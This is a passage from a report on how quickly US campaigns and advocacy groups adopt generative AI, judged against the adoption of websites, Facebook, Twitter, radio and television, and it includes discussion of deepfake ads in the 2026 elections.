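# How Fast Political and Advocacy Groups Adopt AI for Influence, Judged by the History of Campaign Technology

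## The question, the organizations and the terms

Campaign technology means the tools that political organizations use to find supporters, raise money and persuade voters. In the United States these tools have included radio, television, direct mail, websites, social media, voter databases and text messages, and organizations adopted them at very different speeds. Since 2023 campaigns and advocacy groups have been adding generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request.

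Suppose an AI company releases a system with a new ability, such as writing fundraising emails as well as a good copywriter, holding a phone conversation, or changing a stranger's mind about taxes. How long will it take organizations that seek influence to start using it? Can the history of older tools give a usable answer, or is AI too different from them?

In *The Shock of the Old?*, a 2024 essay, the British political scientists Dommett and Power argued for looking back at earlier campaign technology. During the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked with Facebook users' personal data, journalists wrote that such data had given Donald Trump's campaign a decisive advantage, though researchers then had little evidence either way. Later studies found that parties hesitated over new technology, worried about risk and lacked the means to exploit what they bought.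 Dommett and Power concluded that campaign organizations would probably not adopt AI quickly, or use it to its full capacity, for some time. That forecast already looks doubtful in one respect, since Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put that spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. But spending in 2024 was almost nothing, so it could have risen this much even if most campaigns still don't use AI.

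### The organizations

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, classifies political organizations by legal form. A person seeking federal office becomes a candidate after raising or spending more than $5,000, and must then name a campaign committee, which receives contributions and pays expenses. Party committees, such as the Democratic National Committee (DNC) and the Republican National Committee, work at the national, state and local levels and outlast any single candidate.

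Outside spending groups pay for election messages without belonging to a candidate or a party. The best known type is the super PAC (political action committee). According to the FEC's *Types of nonconnected PACs*, a super PAC may accept unlimited sums from individuals, corporations, labor unions and other committees. The Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* explains that it cannot give that money to a candidate or a party. It buys its own ads instead, so it can run an AI-made attack that the candidate who benefits never approved.

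Advocacy groups, such as environmental organizations, gun-rights groups and trade associations, try to influence policy more than to win office. They lobby officials, collect signatures and rally their members both during and between elections. Many are nonprofits that never register as political committees, although the FEC may require them to report certain communications.

Consultants sell advice and services such as polling, advertising and fundraising, and vendors sell software and data, though the two overlap a good deal. *The History of Industry Mediation in Campaigns*, by the Influence Industry Project, describes how such professionals also shape what a campaign tells voters, how often and in what style. Advertising executives were already working in politics in the 1950s, and in 1960 the Republican National Committee formed its own agency, Campaign Associates, from executives who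 shared its views. Consultants help spread technology because they carry tools from one client to the next.

Many political consultants run very small businesses. When the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) surveyed 213 of its members for *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), 57 percent were owners or partners and 37 percent worked in firms of five people or fewer. The owner of such a firm can start using a chatbot right away without anyone's approval. But only 14 percent of members at the smallest firms had company-wide or custom-built AI tools, compared with 61 percent at firms with more than 25 employees.

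### Who decides, who pays and why the calendar matters

Donors supply most of the money. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, reported in *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) that ad spending for the 2026 elections had passed $7 billion by late October. But donors rarely choose the software. In a candidate's campaign, the manager and consultants usually do, in a hurry, and some tools arrive as new features in products the campaign already pays for.

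National committees have more staff and more rules. The DNC bars its employees from using ChatGPT and Claude but lets them use Google's Gemini, as Axios reported in *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). A DNC official said this was because Gemini works well with the committee's existing tools. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, meanwhile, was using AI to make ads, analyze data and find small donors. One office can therefore ban a system that another uses every day, for reasons that have little to do with what the system can do. Clients also have some say. In the AAPC survey, 56 percent of consultants said that clients or prospective clients had asked about their use of AI in the past year.

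An election cycle is the two-year period that ends in a US federal election. All House seats and about a third of Senate seats are up for election every cycle, and the presidency is up every second cycle. Most campaign organizations open and close within a single cycle, so the timing of a tool's release affects whether they can adopt it. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, three weeks after that year's midterm elections, so no campaign could use it in a general election for Congress until 2024. Campaigns would also struggle to adopt a tool released in the September before an election, because by then they have mostly fixed their budgets, contracts and plans.

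Campaigns therefore tend to adopt technology in two-year steps. After each election the staff scatter, and what they learned survives mainly in party committees, consulting firms and vendors' products. Advocacy groups stay open between elections, so they can try a new tool at any time.

None of this carries over neatly to other countries. British law bars parties from buying advertising time on television or radio. They receive free slots instead, under a formula meant to share them fairly. Because of the ban, Britain has no counterpart to the American history of paid television ads, whatever British campaigners may have thought of television.

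### How new tools spread

The standard account of how people adopt new things comes from *Diffusion of Innovations*, a 1962 book by the American sociologist Everett Rogers. "Diffusion" means spread through a population over time. According to the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, Rogers began by studying, with George Beal and Joe Bohlen, when Iowa farmers switched to hybrid seed corn. A few switched early, many more followed within a short time, and then the pace slowed as the last holdouts either switched or refused. Younger and better-educated farmers tended to switch first.

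Rogers sorted adopters into five groups by how early they adopt a technology. Innovators like the technology for its own sake. Early adopters have a problem they want it to solve. The early majority bring it into common use, the late majority adopt it despite their doubts, and laggards resist it. A graph of the number of users over time starts nearly flat, climbs steeply and flattens again, which is why people call it an S-curve. This shape can arise when people copy others who have already tried the technology. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and slow at the end because there are few non-users left.

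In this example, two of 100 imaginary campaign organizations use a new tool in the first cycle. The figures below are invented and follow the logistic formula given in a later section.

| Election cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations using the tool | 2 | 6 | 16 | 36 | 62 | 83 | 94 | 98 |
| New users in that cycle | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 26 | 21 | 11 | 4 |

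More than half of the organizations use the tool by the fifth cycle, eight years after the first. An early count alone is a poor guide to later adoption. In the third cycle, 16 organizations use the tool. A forecaster who assumes that ten more will join each cycle predicts 36 users for the fifth, which is far too low. One who assumes that the total will keep multiplying at its latest rate predicts 114 users, though there are only 100 organizations.

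Early adoption is also a poor guide because some tools never become widely used. Apple introduced the Newton, a handheld computer, in 1993 and had discontinued it by 1998, although many of its functions later became standard on smartphones. Six users in a tool's second election cycle could be the start of an S-curve or the most the tool will ever have. Anyone who studies only well-remembered campaign technologies will leave out the failures and overestimate the next tool's chances.

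Campaigns also have less chance than farmers to learn from their results. A farmer can compare each year's yield with the last, but a campaign gets one result, with hundreds of causes that are hard to separate, and then shuts down. Rogers's curve is still a reasonable first guess for how campaign tools spread, but the learning that drives it probably works less well in politics than it did among Iowa farmers.

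### Base rates and reference classes

A contractor promises a homeowner a new kitchen in six weeks, but 15 of the last 20 kitchens installed on the street were finished at least a month late. Those 20 kitchens are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to predict from. The base rate is how often something happened across the class, in this case 75 percent. A careful homeowner starts from a 75 percent chance of a delay that long, then adjusts for what is special about this contractor and this house. A base rate can also describe how fast something happened, such as the typical delay in weeks.

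Choosing the class is difficult. Suppose four of the 20 kitchens were in old houses like this one, and all four finished late. Those four match the case better, but four is a very small number. The homeowner has no formula for choosing between 75 percent and 100 percent, and reasonable people will differ.

Campaign technology has the same difficulty, made worse because there are fewer than a dozen well-documented tools to compare. It also isn't obvious which of them AI resembles. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America*, an essay on Schneier on Security, treats using AI to interpret opinion data as another step in polling's long shift towards data science. On that view, AI in opinion research should be compared with earlier changes in polling methods. An AI voice that telephones voters seems closer to the automated phone call. A system that argues at length with one voter at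 a time doesn't closely resemble any of the mass media, though it has something in common with a volunteer at the door.

### Generative AI, influence and misuse

Generative AI learns patterns from large amounts of existing text, images, sound or video and produces new material on request. It differs from the older machine learning that campaigns have used to predict which messages will raise the most money. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task with little human direction, for instance by browsing the web and managing files.

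In this report, influence means any attempt to change what people believe about public affairs or what they do about them, such as voting, donating or writing to an official. Most influence is lawful and ordinary. Misuse is influence that deceives people about who is speaking, what someone said or did, or how many people hold a view.

Ads from the 2026 election cycle fall on both sides of that line. Brad Raffensperger, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, used AI to show his rivals wildly firing guns into the air, according to Axios in *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). Hardly anyone would take that scene for news footage. The Texas Democrat Jasmine Crockett used AI to enlarge the crowd in one of her ads, which misleads viewers about her level of support. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, released a deepfake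 (a realistic fabricated video) of Senator Jon Ossoff saying of farms, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram," which Ossoff never said. Collins defended the ad by saying his team was doing what the White House does.

Other cases are harder to classify. The fact-checking site PolitiFact looked at clips that appeared to show James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, reading his own posts from the social network X. He wrote the posts but never made the recordings. By the definition above, the clips are misuse if viewers take them for real, because they deceive viewers about what he did. The AAPC asked its members, who are political consultants, about a similar case, an ad with realistic AI audio of a candidate reading a quotation that had appeared only in print. With a disclosure in the ad, 48 percent thought it ethical and 40 percent unethical. Without one, 76 percent thought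 it unethical. Invented voter testimonials with no disclosure drew the most opposition, at 91 percent.

Misuse can be legal. Federal rules do not require political ads to disclose their use of AI, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), so a federal candidate can, depending on the state, legally use AI to deceive voters. Misuse also does not require AI. PolitiFact judged that people spreading falsehoods in the 2024 election still relied largely on older methods, such as staged pictures and real ones with false descriptions.

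### Capability, use and effect

Three claims about AI and elections each need their own evidence: that a system can do something, that somebody is using it to do that, and that it changes minds. People who write about the subject often treat them as one.

Campaigns can take years to use a capability that is already available. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, says in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) that AI video had been around for a couple of years, but campaigns held back because they worried about ethics and how their own supporters would react. Researchers can also miss AI use that has already begun. Ridout's group finds AI-made ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's viewing, and calls its total an undercount. A campaign's use of a chatbot to draft memos is even harder for researchers to detect.

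Commentators most often skip the step from showing that campaigns use AI to showing that it has an effect. Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, found that many candidates were embracing AI but that it remained unclear whether the ads would bring out voters. Dommett and Power's essay contains one prediction about use and one about effect. They based their expectation of slow adoption on how parties had treated earlier tools, and their expectation that deepfakes would harden existing opinions on research into how readers respond to false news. Rapid adoption would prove the first prediction wrong without showing whether the second is right.

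Campaigns also buy tools without waiting for proof that they work. A manager may pay for a tool because a rival has it, because a consultant recommends it, or because it makes ads cheaper. Republican operatives gave Axios the last reason for their AI ads. Wide use is therefore weak evidence that a tool persuades anyone. Dommett and Power quote the political scientist Philip Cowley's stronger claim that the more attention a campaign technique gets, the less it matters.

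## What counts as adoption, tested on websites and social media

Saying that campaigns use a tool can mean that one candidate has tried it, that most candidates have it, or that staff depend on it every day. Years can separate these stages, so anyone measuring how fast campaigns adopt technology has to choose which one to time. Websites are the best test because researchers began counting them early and recorded what campaigns did with them. Facebook and Twitter followed about a decade later and spread faster.

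### Four levels of adoption

First use is the first documented use of a technology by any campaign or advocacy group. Majority use is reached when more than half of a stated group of organizations use the technology at all. Routine use is regular use in ordinary work, rather than a trial or a token presence. Skilled use takes advantage of what the technology does better than older tools, and it requires staff who know how to do that. The adoption lag is the time from a stated starting point, such as commercial release, to one of these levels.

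In a hypothetical group of 100 campaigns that could each put a donation form online, the first does so in 2000 and the 51st in 2004, so majority use comes four years after first use. By then, perhaps 20 of the 51 have reached routine use, meaning they check the form every week. Five have reached skilled use, meaning someone tests which wording brings in the most money. A journalist in 2004 could truthfully report that either 51 percent or 5 percent of campaigns had adopted online fundraising, depending on whether adoption meant any use or skilled use.

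First use and majority use depend on how many organizations have adopted a tool, while routine and skilled use describe how a single organization works with it. A forecaster can combine the two and ask when most campaigns reached routine use. This question is often more useful but harder to answer, because outsiders can see that a form exists but not how often anybody looks at it.

The date of first use depends on one campaign, the earliest to adopt, so researchers who search more campaigns can only push that date earlier. Majority use begins when more than half of the organizations counted use the tool, and including organizations with little money or staff usually delays it. Several of the disagreements below are really about which organizations to count.

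### Candidate websites, 1994 to 2006

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, launched the first website in August 1991, and by mid-1994 there were still fewer than 3,000, according to *20 Years Ago* (Casey, 2014). Some accounts credit the first campaign site, which also dates from 1994, to Jerry Estruth, a Democrat running for the House in California, and others to Dianne Feinstein, a Democratic senator from the same state. Casey worked for Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, whose office announced the first website for any member of Congress on June 2, 1994. That site served Kennedy's Senate office, not his campaign, so he comes first only if the definition of adoption includes official work.

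All three sites date from 1994, so the dispute doesn't affect a lag measured in election cycles. Very few voters could have seen any of them, and four years later most House candidates still had no site.

By October 1998 more than two thirds of the candidates for the Senate and for open House seats (those with no incumbent running) had websites. *The Technological Development of Candidate Websites* (Druckman, Kifer and Parkin, 2007) cites another count from that year, covering all major-party candidates, in which 72 percent of Senate candidates but only 35 percent of House candidates had sites. The two counts are compatible because the first left out House incumbents and their challengers, who make up most of the House field. By 2004 the shares were 92 percent for the Senate and 81 percent for the House.

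Senate candidates had therefore passed the halfway mark within four years of first use. House candidates passed it in 2000, 2002 or 2004, a lag of six to ten years. In 1998, the combined share for both chambers was below 40 percent, because House candidates outnumber Senate candidates by more than ten to one.

Candidates for state office seem to have adopted online campaigning later still. Many were trying it for the first time in 2004, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Campaigns Still an Art, Not a Science* (2004), although Jesse Ventura had mobilized supporters through email and a website when he won the governorship of Minnesota in 1998.

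One count seems to contradict the others. The Bivings Group, a Washington public relations agency, found that 55 percent of Senate candidates had websites in 2002 and 97 percent in 2006 (reported in Glaser 2006, *Campaigns 2.0: Most Senate Candidates Shy Away from Blogs, Podcasts*).

| Election | Candidates counted | Share with a website | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Senate, major parties | 72% | Druckman and colleagues |
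| 1998 | House, major parties | 35% | Druckman and colleagues |
| 2002 | Senate, major parties | 55% | Glaser |
| 2004 | Senate, major parties | 92% | Druckman and colleagues |
| 2004 | House, major parties | 81% | Druckman and colleagues |
| 2006 | Senate, major parties | 97% | Glaser |

Just after the 2002 election, the Institute for Politics, Democracy and the Internet interviewed staff from 33 of the closest races, and most said they had noticed campaign sites multiplying, according to Pew Research Center's *Online campaigners, citizens, and portals in the 2002 elections*. Reading down the table's Senate rows suggests instead that candidates gave up websites in 2002 and later returned to them.

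The studies probably counted different people at different times of year. Researchers made the two-thirds count in October 1998, after the parties had chosen their nominees and campaigns were fully under way. Glaser's article appeared in June 2006, before many states had held their primaries. If the agency also counted that early in the year in 2002, it would have included candidates who had not built a site yet and some who lost their primaries and never built one. Glaser gives no date for the 2002 count, so this explanation is unproven.

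The two parties also nominate only about 70 Senate candidates in a cycle, so a gap of 17 percentage points is about a dozen campaigns. Different states voted in the two years, so the safest comparison is between 1998 and 2004, when the same seats were up for election because senators serve six-year terms. The share of candidates with websites rose from 72 to 92 percent between those elections.

### What campaigns did with their websites

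Fundraising shows how far the use of a campaign website could lag behind owning one. In 2000 and 2002 a solid majority of congressional campaign sites explained how to give money, and a slim majority could accept it online. But in 2000 only 3 percent of House candidates asked for money on the page that held their contribution form. Campaigns already routinely requested specific sums in letters, in phone calls and at events. Doing the same on a web page took one sentence and no new software, so cost cannot explain the omission. Some campaigns may have asked by email instead, which the institute did not count.

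A few candidates did far better, though skilled use of the internet was still rare. Martha Fuller Clark, who lost a House race in New Hampshire in 2002, raised about half a million dollars online, which was 30 percent of her contributions from individuals.

In the 2002 interviews, the institute asked staff to rate the internet from 1 to 5 for ten campaign tasks. Research and dealing with the press scored highest, while advertising and testing messages scored lowest. Routine use seems to have come first in work that voters never saw. Staff were not especially eager to do more online, with 51 percent saying they would put more effort into their website next time and 45 percent saying they would not. Most could not name an online campaign that had impressed them.

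By 2006 nearly every Senate candidate had a website, but only 23 percent had a blog and 5 percent a podcast. Part of this gap exists because blogs and podcasts were newer and had had less time to spread. But Senate campaigns almost certainly knew about blogs, since Howard Dean's had been the big online story of the 2004 presidential race. The Bivings Group suggested that candidates were too busy to write one, that money was short, and that consultants feared bloggers would pull a candidate to the left or right. Challengers took the risk more often, with 32 percent blogging compared with 10 percent of incumbents. Todd Zeigler, who ran the agency's online work, added that many campaigns without a blog were courting other people's bloggers, which nobody could count.

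Leaving out a feature can also be a sensible choice. Druckman and colleagues examined 444 congressional campaign sites from 2002 and 2004 for features that paper leaflets couldn't offer. Candidates in close races used more sophisticated presentation features, such as video, but were less advanced in interactive features such as forums and content tailored to each visitor. The researchers attribute this to control of the message, since interactive features let visitors wander away from it and candidates in close races have the most to lose when that happens. A researcher who scores sites by their interactive features will therefore rate some of the most careful campaigns as the least skilled.

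With these reservations, websites give a different lag at each level.

| Level | Date reached | Years after the first campaign site |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 1994 | 0 |
| Majority use, Senate candidates | By 1998 | 4 at most |
| Majority use, House candidates | 2000 to 2004 | 6 to 10 |
| Routine use for research and press work, close races | By 2002 | 8 at most |
| Skilled fundraising by most House candidates | Not by 2000 | More than 6 |

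The entry for routine use is based on interviews in close, well-staffed races, so the typical House campaign probably reached that stage later. The last entry is based on a low standard for skill, an explicit request for money.

### Facebook, 2006 to 2012

For the 2006 elections, Facebook created a profile for every candidate for Congress or governor, with the candidate's name, office and contact details. It sent the passwords to the two parties' national committees, which passed them on. Users could declare support for a candidate who had never logged in. Counting profiles that autumn would therefore have classed every candidate as an adopter, whether or not they had used the site.

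Williams and Gulati (2009), in *Explaining Facebook Support in the 2008 Congressional Election Cycle*, used a stricter test, counting only candidates whose campaigns had activated their profiles. In 2006, 32 percent of Senate candidates and 13 percent of House candidates met it. By 2008, Facebook had replaced the ready-made profiles with pages that a candidate's own representative had to create, and 89.6 percent of Senate candidates and 72.4 percent of House candidates had one. Creating a page probably took more effort than activating a profile, so the change in measure is unlikely to explain the jump. House candidates' adoption of Facebook rose from 13 to 72 percent in one cycle, while website adoption took three cycles to rise from 35 to 81 percent. Pages were free, which one campaign worker called their biggest benefit.

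The House average for 2008 combines groups at very different stages of adoption. Among incumbents, 93.2 percent had pages, compared with 70.8 percent of candidates for open seats and 48.9 percent of challengers. Democrats were also more likely to have pages than Republicans, at 78.7 percent compared with 65.7 percent.

Many of these pages had little on them. In Williams and Gulati's random sample of 200 House candidates, about a third of those with Facebook supporters had posted campaign events and 43 percent had posted videos. Campaign staff told the researchers they could not keep up with regular posting, often had nothing new to post, and needed somebody young or technically minded to do it. One worker on a House campaign in Pennsylvania called Facebook "a very minimal aspect of campaigns now" but expected every campaign to use it more in future.

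The clearest percentages for 2010 come from close races. Nielsen and Vaccari studied 224 major-party candidates in the 112 most competitive House districts in *Do People "Like" Politicians on Facebook?* (2013). All had websites, 99 percent were on Facebook, 97 percent had a YouTube channel and 91 percent were on Twitter. These candidates had more money and more reason to try every online tool than the average House candidate, so their figures should not be applied to the whole field.

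Gulati and Williams's *The Diffusion of Innovations and Online Campaigns* covers more than 2,400 House candidates from 2006, 2008 and 2010. Facebook adoption rose quickly between 2006 and 2008 and kept rising in 2010. They found that challengers were more likely to adopt early, which seems inconsistent with the 2008 shares. The likely reason is that their statistical model compares candidates with similar funding in similar races. Challengers usually have less money than incumbents, and money strongly predicted adoption. Once they had joined, incumbents used Facebook more than challengers did.

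By 2012 only a small minority of candidates were not on Facebook. Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Social Media and Campaign 2012*, found them mostly among challengers and candidates for open seats, among older and poorly funded candidates, and in races that were not close. Party made no difference overall. Some of these candidates barely campaigned, with little money and no real chance of winning. They were absent from Facebook more because their campaigns were weak than because of anything about Facebook. Such campaigns are one reason adoption among candidates often stops short of 100 percent.

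### Twitter in the House of Representatives

Twitter opened to the public in 2006, and members of Congress began to use it in April 2007. By late January 2010, 33 percent of House members had accounts, including 54.5 percent of Republicans and 18.7 percent of Democrats (Williams and Gulati, 2010, *Communicating with Constituents in 140 Characters or Less*). Democrats led on Facebook, so neither party was consistently the earlier adopter.

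By late May, 183 of 438 members, or 42 percent, had joined, according to a separate count. In November, Nielsen and Vaccari found 91 percent of their candidates on Twitter. The first two counts covered sitting members, many of whom used Twitter to report on their legislative work, while the third covered people in close races who were looking for votes. The last jump therefore does not mean that adoption more than doubled in six months. A writer could cite any of the three figures as the rate of Twitter adoption in American politics in 2010.

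Williams and Gulati also distinguished between having an account, using it, and attracting an audience, which adoption counts tend to merge. The median member with an account had sent 175 tweets, or roughly one every two days for someone who joined in January 2009, which is routine use by most standards. Younger members and those with more urban districts were more likely to have an account, but neither age nor district predicted how much a member tweeted. Heavy use did not guarantee an audience. Ron Paul of Texas had sent 5,133 tweets, more than any other member, but had 2,146 followers, while John Boehner, the Republican leader in the House, had 21,264 followers.

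Presidential campaigns were posting at a faster pace by 2012. Pew Research Center (2012) counted 782 posts by the two campaigns across their websites, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube over 14 days in June, five months before the election. That is an average of about 28 posts a day per campaign.

### Did members copy colleagues who did well?

Copying is one possible cause of the S-curve. Chi and Yang (2010), in *Twitter Adoption in Congress*, tested whether House members joined Twitter sooner when earlier adopters had done well there. For each of the 183 members who had joined by May 24, 2010, they counted the days from Barack Obama's first tweet, on April 29, 2007, to the member's own first tweet. The average delay was 695 days. Only Eric Cantor, a Republican from Virginia, had started before Obama.

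Their measure of success was the number of followers divided by the number of tweets. For each new adopter they averaged this ratio over all the members who had joined before, and they estimated an equation of this form:

days to adopt = a + b × (average followers per tweet among earlier adopters) + effects of the member's own traits + error

If b is negative, members joined sooner when their predecessors had done better. Chi and Yang expected this because an account with few followers exposes a politician's weak support. A cautious member will therefore wait to see how colleagues fare, and good results give that member less reason to keep waiting. In Chi and Yang's main estimate, an increase of eight followers per tweet (one standard deviation) was associated with joining about 112 days sooner.

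The 112-day figure is probably much too high. Members who joined within days of each other had read the same news about Twitter, which could have prompted them to join regardless of their colleagues' results. When Chi and Yang allowed for this by letting each member's error depend on the previous member's, the effect shrank to about three days. It was still statistically significant, but very small compared with the average delay of nearly two years.

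The design can also easily produce a false result. Because members are listed in the order they joined, days to adopt must rise from each adopter to the next. If average success among predecessors happens to drift downward over the same list, the equation will show a peer effect even if no member was watching the others. Such a drift is plausible because Cantor had about 105 followers per tweet, against about 13 for a typical member. An average that starts with him will tend to fall as ordinary members join. The effect kept its direction when Chi and Yang controlled for each member's place in the order, and also when they separately left out members with fewer than 50 predecessors.

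Another weakness is that the follower counts all come from a single day in 2010, so the success that a member supposedly saw in 2008 includes followers whom colleagues gained later. The main estimates also cover only members who joined, so they cannot show whether seeing a colleague succeed would have persuaded the 255 who had not.

Chi and Yang's companion paper (2010), *Twitter Adoption in Congress: Who Tweets First?*, looked at how many colleagues had joined Twitter rather than how well they had done on it. A one-standard-deviation rise in the number of adopters on a member's committees brought adoption forward by about three days. First tweets also clustered around the presidential inauguration in January 2009, when a new Congress had just begun and offices were hiring staff. The political calendar may have mattered more than either the number of colleagues on Twitter or their success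 there.

In their study of three elections, Gulati and Williams found that House candidates were more likely to adopt Facebook early when others in their state had done so, but peer adoption was unrelated to how much they used it. Copying may explain why so many pages appeared so quickly and then remained nearly empty.

### What a bare percentage can tell a forecaster

Published figures differ on what share of House candidates had adopted Facebook by 2008. Williams and Gulati's count of pages gives 72.4 percent. Chi and Yang's companion paper cites earlier work by the same pair for a figure of 69.9 percent, described as active users among candidates. In their 2010 paper on Twitter, Williams and Gulati give 49.8 percent for House candidates in 2008 and 48 percent for incumbents, though they had found pages for 93.2 percent of incumbents a year earlier. They mention the lower figures in passing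 and do not define them. The difference could come from leaving out empty pages, from counting on another date, or from a mistake. The choice of figure determines whether House candidates count as having reached majority use.

A well-defined adoption percentage sets an upper limit on routine use. If 33 percent of House members had Twitter accounts in January 2010, at most 33 percent were using their own accounts routinely. Low figures are therefore informative, provided that researchers could see most of the use. High figures leave much more open. For example, 97 percent of Senate candidates had websites in 2006, but anywhere from almost none to almost all of those candidates could have used them skillfully.

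The percentage also doesn't measure reach. In Nielsen and Vaccari's close races, the median candidate had 1,806 Facebook supporters and 365 Twitter followers, in districts of about 700,000 people. Steve Kagen, a Democrat from Wisconsin, was on all four platforms but had only 88 Twitter followers. A small audience can still be useful. An aide to Jason Chaffetz, a Republican congressman from Utah, told Williams and Gulati that many of his Twitter followers were reporters, who sometimes turned his tweets into stories. Nielsen and Vaccari thought social media mattered more for indirect communication about politics than for reaching voters directly.

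To interpret an adoption figure, a forecaster needs to know which organizations the researchers counted, when they counted them, and what qualified as adoption. Surveys of AI use often don't define what counts as use, so a consultant who once asked a chatbot for a slogan and a firm that runs its whole fundraising operation on AI may both say they use it.

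## When to start the clock, tested on radio, television, direct mail and texting

House candidates reached majority use of websites six to ten years after the first campaign site, or nine to thirteen years after the first website of any kind. The choice of starting point changes the lag by only three years for websites, but it can reduce the lag for television from 25 years to one.

The clock can reasonably start at any of at least four points. Invention is when someone shows that a technology works. Commercial release is when the public can buy it. Audience reach is when a stated share of voters can receive what a campaign sends, which for radio and television meant owning a set. Vendor arrival is when a firm offers the tool to campaigns as a finished service, which they can buy without needing engineers. A lag counted from invention includes the years engineers spent developing the technology,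 while a lag counted from a vendor's first offer mostly measures how long campaigns hesitated.

Each lag below ends at the first presidential election in which national campaigns used the tool heavily, because historians of radio and television wrote mainly about presidential campaigns. Presidential campaigns are few and rich, and House candidates probably took longer to adopt new tools.

### Radio, 1920 to 1928

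On November 2, 1920, the Pittsburgh station KDKA broadcast the results of that day's presidential election. Chester (1969), in *Radio, Television and American Politics*, calls this the first scheduled and advertised radio program in American history. Governing's *A Short History of Politicians and Their Love for Technology* puts the audience at 100 listeners.

Politicians began broadcasting almost at once. President Warren Harding inaugurated a high-powered station on Long Island on November 5, 1921, and John Hylan, the mayor of New York, gave his first radio address the next day. In August 1922 WEAF, a New York station that AT&T had set up to sell airtime to sponsors, broadcast its first commercial program. From then on, a campaign could in principle buy airtime.

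The national parties first used radio in the 1924 election, when stations carried both conventions live, according to the Reagan Library's *American Elections and Campaigns* (2022). Chester puts the Republican national committee's radio spending that year at $120,000 and the Democrats' at $40,000. The Republicans ran their own station from their New York headquarters for the last two weeks of the campaign.

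Few people could hear political broadcasts in 1924, when only about 5 percent of American households had a radio. That share is an estimate, because the Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets* counts 1.25 million households with a radio that year but gives no total number of households. The table also counts 12 million households with radios in April 1930, and American RadioWorks, a public radio documentary unit, puts that year's share at just over 40 percent. Together, these figures imply nearly 30 million households in 1930 and somewhat fewer in 1924. Pacific Standard's *‘Speeches Must Be Short’* puts the 1924 share at about 10 percent, which better fits the 2.75 million households with radios that the Census Bureau counts for 1925.

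By 1928, 8 million households had radios, a little over a quarter of the total. NBC had opened the first national radio network in the fall of 1926. In June 1928 the writer Earl Reeves observed that "in 1924 a really comprehensive radio campaign was impossible," in an article excerpted in Popular Science's *7 Ways We Thought The Radio Would Transform Presidential Debates* (2012). In 1928 the Democrats spent $650,000 on radio, 18 percent of their national committee's expenses, and the Republicans spent $435,000, or 10 percent of theirs. Local broadcasts brought the total for both parties to around $2 million.

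Divided by the number of radio households, these sums show that the two national committees together spent about 13 cents per household in 1924 and 14 cents in 1928. On these figures, the parties bought more radio as more people acquired sets. But the 1924 figures are shaky. In February 1929, the magazine Radio Broadcast put 1924 spending at only $40,000 to $50,000 for each party, or 6 to 8 cents per household combined. If that estimate is right, spending grew about twice as fast as the audience.

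Evidence about other candidates is anecdotal. Senator Harry New of Indiana spoke to his constituents by radio in March 1922. Henry Field, who owned a radio station, beat Senator Smith Brookhart in Iowa's 1932 Republican primary. Chester collects many such cases but doesn't count the candidates who stayed off the air, so we can't tell from his book when most candidates were using radio. He also makes slips, such as writing that only 24 stations were operating nationwide in 1924, though the Census Bureau lists 530 for that year. He may have meant the stations that carried the conventions.

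### Television, 1927 to 1954

In April 1927 Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, spoke from Washington in the first long-distance television broadcast. In August 1928 General Electric's station in Schenectady carried Al Smith, the Democratic candidate for president, accepting his nomination in Albany, fifteen miles away. A campaign thus first used television 13 years before the federal government licensed the first commercial television stations, on July 1, 1941. It would be odd to call the Democrats of 1928 early adopters, because they were letting engineers try an experiment with their candidate.

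The Second World War then held television back, and the Federal Communications Commission approved no new stations from September 1948 to April 1952 while engineers worked out which channels to use. The Census Bureau counts 172,000 households with a set in 1948. Chester cites estimates of 350,000 and 700,000 sets for that year, and television manufacturers later put the number at about 1.2 million by the end of it.

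That year Rosser Reeves, of the Ted Bates advertising agency, proposed that Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, fill the closest states with spots (ads of a minute or less) in the last two or three weeks of the campaign. Dewey replied, "I don't think it would be dignified," according to *The Spot* (Diamond, 1984), a history of political advertising on television. Reeves told Diamond the story 35 years later and still thought the spots might have won Dewey the election. That is hard to believe, because television reached at most 3 percent of homes at the time.

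Dewey soon changed his mind about television. He answered voters' questions on the air for eighteen hours when he ran for reelection as governor of New York in 1950. Other candidates also used television that year, including Richard Nixon and Robert Taft in their Senate races.

In one day in September 1952, Dwight Eisenhower recorded 40 short answers to questions from ordinary voters, mostly from scripts by Reeves. Stations in 40 states began showing 28 of these spots in mid-October. The Democrats spent $1.5 million on television that year, but nearly all of it went to eighteen half-hour slots for speeches and only $77,000 to airtime for spots. Most strategists still preferred the half-hour speech, according to the Museum of the Moving Image's *1952 Eisenhower VS. Stevenson*. Both parties had adopted television by 1952, but only the Republicans had adopted the spot on any scale. When the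 Democrat Adlai Stevenson ran again in 1956, finding a firm to handle his ads was a priority, according to Wisconsin Public Television's *The 30 Second Candidate*.

Chester puts the cost of the Eisenhower spots at about $1.5 million, and the Museum of the Moving Image's *Curator's Choice* puts it at nearly $2 million. But Reeves said, "We have no idea how much was actually spent," because local Republican groups borrowed the films and bought their own time. Chester also reports a survey of 110 stations that found nearly $3 million of political television spending, 55 percent of it Republican. The Republican share, about $1.65 million, is too little to cover both $1.5 million of spots and the $267,000 that Eisenhower's election-eve program cost. Either the survey missed some spending or the estimates for the spots are too high.

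### How many people could watch in 1952

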